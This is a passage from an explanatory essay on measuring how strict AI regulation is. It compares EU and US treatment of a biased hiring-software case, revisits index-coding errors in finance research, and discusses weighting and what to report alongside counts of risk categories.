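The researchers have not yet applied the whole framework to complete portfolios. They say it evaluates what a portfolio provides on paper and doesn't estimate how well the rules are enforced. A country with a well-drafted enforcement clause and no inspectors could therefore score well on that clause, though it should lose points elsewhere if its documents give the regulator no staff or budget.

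### One case in two legal systems

Comparative lawyers also use the *functional method*, in which they ask how each legal system would resolve the same set of facts. *The Trento Common Core Project* (Mattei and Bussani, 1995) describes a large European effort to apply this method to contract, property and tort law. Experts from each country receive the same hypothetical cases. They report how the courts would decide each one, whether statutes and legal scholars point to the same answer, and which outside factors, such as procedure or social conditions, affect the result. If a circumstance matters in one country, the experts have to address it for every country. This helps the project detect identically worded rules that lead to different decisions.

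Suppose a 58-year-old applies for a job at a company with 500 employees. The company ranks applicants with software from an outside vendor. The software learned from past hiring decisions and puts most people over 50 near the bottom, although nobody intended this. The applicant gets an automatic rejection.

The EU regulates this case by enumeration, since Annex III of the AI Act lists recruitment software. American federal law has no such list, but the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 imposes a general duty not to discriminate against workers aged 40 or over, whatever method an employer uses.

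| Question | European Union | United States, federal law |
|---|---|---|
| What must the companies do before anyone complains? | Nothing under the AI Act's high-risk rules until December 2027. After that, the vendor must examine its training data for bias and make human oversight possible | Nothing specific, although testing the software could help them avoid liability |
| What must the applicant show? | Facts that suggest age discrimination. The employer must then disprove it or justify the practice | That the software disadvantages older people and, in some courts, that the employer intended this |
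| What can the applicant win? | A remedy under national equality law, usually compensation | Lost pay, doubled if the violation was wilful |
| What else do the companies risk? | From December 2027, fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaching the high-risk duties | A lawsuit on behalf of thousands of applicants |

In December 2026, the applicant would have to rely on general discrimination law in both places. The EU's list will make a difference a year later, mainly by requiring the vendor to look for discrimination before it harms anyone. Counting categories would already add hiring to the EU's total, but would add nothing to the United States' total at either date.

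The American answer also depends on where the applicant lives. Federal appeals courts in Atlanta (2016) and Chicago (2019) held that job applicants can't use the part of the 1967 Act that covers unintentional discrimination. Other courts have allowed such claims, so the same words can make an employer liable in California but not in Illinois.

A real case with similar facts is *Mobley v. Workday*, in which job applicants are suing a company that sells hiring software. In June, Sellers (2026) reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that a federal judge had refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), more than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On November 10, Workday asked the judge to break up this group. It argues that it made none of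 the hiring decisions and that there is no evidence its AI scored these applicants.

The decision on whether people can sue as a group could matter more than any list of risks, even though the rules on group lawsuits aren't specific to age, hiring or AI. Suppose each claim is worth $20,000 and a lawsuit costs $50,000 to bring. If we ignore the rules on who pays the lawyers, nobody would sue alone, but 15,000 people together would have claims worth $300 million.

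New York City's law on hiring software requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit and tell applicants about the software. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age, so it wouldn't have to detect the problem in this case. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day and says that a state audit in December 2025 found fault with the city's enforcement. Mills also describes a Connecticut law, in effect since October 2026, as the strictest state provision on employers' liability, because it bars them from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims. That provision may add little if courts would have rejected the defence anyway.

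The functional method measures what the law would do to a defendant, so it comes much closer to strictness than a count does. But one case can't represent a whole regime. China might look lenient in the hiring case and very strict in a case about a chatbot that criticises the government. A researcher who uses fifty cases has to decide how much weight to give each one. The experts may also have to guess, as they would about Workday. Even a correct answer about the law doesn't show how many rejected applicants ever find out what happened to them.

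Researchers can also use this method to produce numerical scores. In *The Law and Economics of Self-Dealing*, La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and colleagues (2005) worked with law firms to build an index of how well 72 countries protect small shareholders when company insiders make deals that benefit themselves. They based the index on the rules that govern one transaction, such as rules on who must approve it and how shareholders can sue. The index generally predicted stock market outcomes better than an older index that added up separate shareholder rights.

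### What companies pay, suffer and withhold

Researchers can also skip the legal text and observe what happens to companies, but each kind of evidence mixes strictness with something else.

The cost of compliance depends on which industries a place has. Levinson (1999), in *An Industry-Adjusted Index of State Environmental Compliance Costs*, found that industry mix explained much of the difference in environmental compliance costs between American states. Suppose environmental law costs chemical companies 5% of their output and software companies 0.5%. In a state where chemicals make up 80% of output and software 20%, the average cost is 4.1%. If the shares are reversed, the average is 1.4% under the same law. A country with many banks and hospitals could likewise spend more on AI compliance than a mostly agricultural country, even if its rules were no stricter.

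Brunel and Levinson (2016), in *Measuring the Stringency of Environmental Regulations*, list four conceptual obstacles to measuring strictness. One is industrial composition, and another is that regulations have many dimensions. A third is simultaneity, meaning that causes can run both ways. For example, a government may pass strict AI rules because accidents are common, so a high accident rate doesn't prove that its rules are lax. The last is capital vintage, meaning that costs depend on the age of a company's equipment, partly because new rules often exempt old factories. Because of the AI Act's exemption for older high-risk systems, a survey in 2028 could likewise find low costs at established companies and high costs at new ones.

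The number of enforcement actions depends on how many companies break the law as well as on how many the regulator catches:

*enforcement actions = companies × share that break the law × share of those that the regulator catches*

Two countries with 1,000 companies each could both report 10 enforcement actions even if a company that breaks the law is 25 times as likely to be caught in the first country as in the second. This would happen if 20 companies broke the law in the first country and the regulator caught half of them, while 500 broke it in the second and the regulator caught 2%. A researcher would need random inspections, or some other estimate of how many companies break the law, to detect this difference.

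Products that companies change or withhold are striking evidence, particularly of bans, which may not show up in compliance budgets. But companies have many reasons to withhold a product. In June 2024, Apple said it would delay its new AI features in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, which is a competition law, so the delay was not evidence that the AI Act was strict. A company may also skip a country because few customers there speak a language its product supports, or announce a delay to put pressure on regulators. To judge whether a law was the reason, it helps to know what the company did in similar markets at the same time and whether it changed course when the law changed.

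### The index that failed a recount

A richer index can also go badly wrong. "Law and Finance", a 1998 paper by La Porta and three other economists, scored 49 countries on six shareholder rights, such as the right to vote by mail, with one point for each right. More than a hundred published studies later used the index.

In *'Law and Finance' Revisited*, Spamann (2008) recoded 46 of the countries with the help of local lawyers, using 15 pages of instructions and providing 197 pages of documentation. The recoding changed the scores of 33 countries. The correlation between the old and corrected scores was only 0.53, so the old scores account for about 28% of the variation in the corrected ones. The United States fell from 5, the highest score in the sample, to 2, the lowest.

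Many of the errors were inconsistencies. Austria and Germany had almost identical provisions giving existing shareholders the first chance to buy new shares, but only Austria got a point. By Spamann's reading, 44 of the 46 countries gave minority shareholders a way to challenge major decisions or sell their shares back to the company, but only 24 got a point for this in the original index.

The corrections undid some famous findings. In the original index, countries with English-style common law appeared to protect shareholders better than countries with civil codes, and better protection appeared to go with larger stock markets and less concentrated ownership. *The "Antidirector Rights Index" Revisited* (Spamann 2010), the published version of the paper, confirms that the corrected index supports none of these claims. One later finding, that capital flows more efficiently where investors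 have stronger rights, survived the corrections.

La Porta's group revised the index after seeing an early draft of Spamann's work, but Spamann objects to the new version too. One point in the index depends on whether companies can stop shareholders from selling their shares in the days before a meeting. A country loses the point if its law expressly lets companies do this, but keeps it if the law leaves companies free to write their own rules, which has the same effect. Spamann complains that this "counts nomenclature, rather than actual legal rules". Counting AI risks has a similar problem when it credits a law that names fraud but not a general law that already forbids it.

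This index had only six yes-or-no questions about an old and well-documented area of law. Researchers who score AI laws on dozens of graded criteria have many more chances to be inconsistent, so they should publish their scoring instructions and the legal passage each score is based on.

More sophisticated text analysis still doesn't measure strictness. *Unleashing Innovation, Leashing Responsibility* (Nizza, 2025) uses software to compare the words in the EU's AI Act with those in four of President Trump's executive orders. Words such as "compliance" and "provider" are common in the Act, while words such as "promote" and "leadership" are common in the orders. The difference helps show how the two governments present their policies. But executive orders mostly instruct officials, and one of the four is about permits for data centres, so the vocabulary would differ even if other American laws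 were very strict.

### Choosing the weights

Even perfectly accurate scores have to be combined somehow. Suppose country X scores 5 for the range of risks it covers and 2 for enforcement, while country Y scores 2 and 4. If *w* is the weight on coverage and the rest goes to enforcement, the totals are:

*X = 5w + 2(1 − w)*

*Y = 2w + 4(1 − w)*

X ranks higher if *w* is above 0.4, and Y ranks higher if it is below 0.4. With equal weights, X scores 3.5 and Y scores 3. With three quarters of the weight on enforcement, X scores 2.75 and Y scores 3.5. Neither country's law determines the right weight, which depends on whether the reader cares more about breadth or enforcement.

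Equal weights are also a choice. Prabhakar and colleagues give each of their five categories 20% by default and divide this equally among the criteria in the category. The range of risks is one of five criteria in its category, so it counts for 4% of the total. Enforceability is one of six in another category, so it counts for 3.3%. Legal force is one of at least four parts of enforceability, so it counts for at most 0.83%. Singapore's 2 and the EU's 5 on legal force would therefore separate their overall scores by at most 0.025 points on a five-point scale. A whole category is for measures such as support for innovation and economic growth, which don't constrain companies.

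The researchers don't present their total as a measure of strictness. They advise readers to start with the category results, and they require anyone who changes the default weights to declare the new ones before scoring and to report the default result too. This stops evaluators from adjusting the weights to put a preferred country first, but it doesn't establish which weights are right.

Researchers can rank two countries without weighting the components of strictness if one country scores at least as high as the other on every component and higher on at least one. If each country scores higher on some components, the accurate conclusion is often that each is stricter in some respects.

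Combined scores can also hide disagreement. Xie (2018), in *International Regulatory Indexes at a Glance*, compared the Fraser Institute's and the Heritage Foundation's indices of economic freedom. They ranked the United States similarly in 2015, at 12th and 11th, but the correlation between their scores for American regulation from 2000 to 2015 was only 0.39 and wasn't statistically significant.

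*Measuring Environmental Policy Stringency in OECD Countries* reports that its composite index correlates fairly highly with surveys of how strict people think the rules are and with measures based on environmental outcomes. This is better evidence that an index measures strictness than agreement between two counts of the same texts, because surveys and pollution data are unlikely to share the same errors. Strictness is also easier to compare in environmental policy than in AI policy, because some environmental instruments, such as emissions taxes, already have a price.

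### Where counting works

Counting is a sound way to check a single text for gaps. A drafter can go through a taxonomy, mark what a bill covers, and ask whether each omission is deliberate or covered by another law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* does something similar across jurisdictions, recording confirmed absences as well as provisions. Sixteen of the twenty have provisions in at least three of its four areas, but only 22% of provisions are in binding law. Its most useful finding is that, outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally requires developers to evaluate their general-purpose models.

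A count can also track one regime over time if the drafting style and the legal effect of each entry stay the same. The EU's list of banned practices meets both conditions, so its growth in 2026 represents two new prohibitions, but it doesn't show whether the AI Act as a whole became stricter.

People who build safety tests need category counts for a different purpose, to make sure they haven't neglected a topic. The categories don't have to be equally important for this, but each needs enough prompts. AIR-Bench has about 18 prompts per category, so a single answer changes a model's refusal rate in a typical category by more than five percentage points. A finer taxonomy would need more prompts overall to give equally precise results.

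### What to report with a count

Anyone who publishes a count of risk categories should include enough information for readers to see what it leaves out:

- the taxonomy, the level at which the researcher counted, the documents included and the cutoff date
- how many of the categories come with binding duties that already apply, and how many appear only in recitals, guidance, proposals or postponed provisions
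- any catch-all clauses, with the unnamed risks they would probably cover
- general laws that cover the missing categories, or a statement that nobody checked
- the totals under other reasonable groupings, and whether the ranking changes

For the EU in 2024, a better comparison would state that the AI Act has mandatory requirements for 7 of the AIR taxonomy's 23 risk categories, and would name the national criminal and liability laws that cover some of the others.
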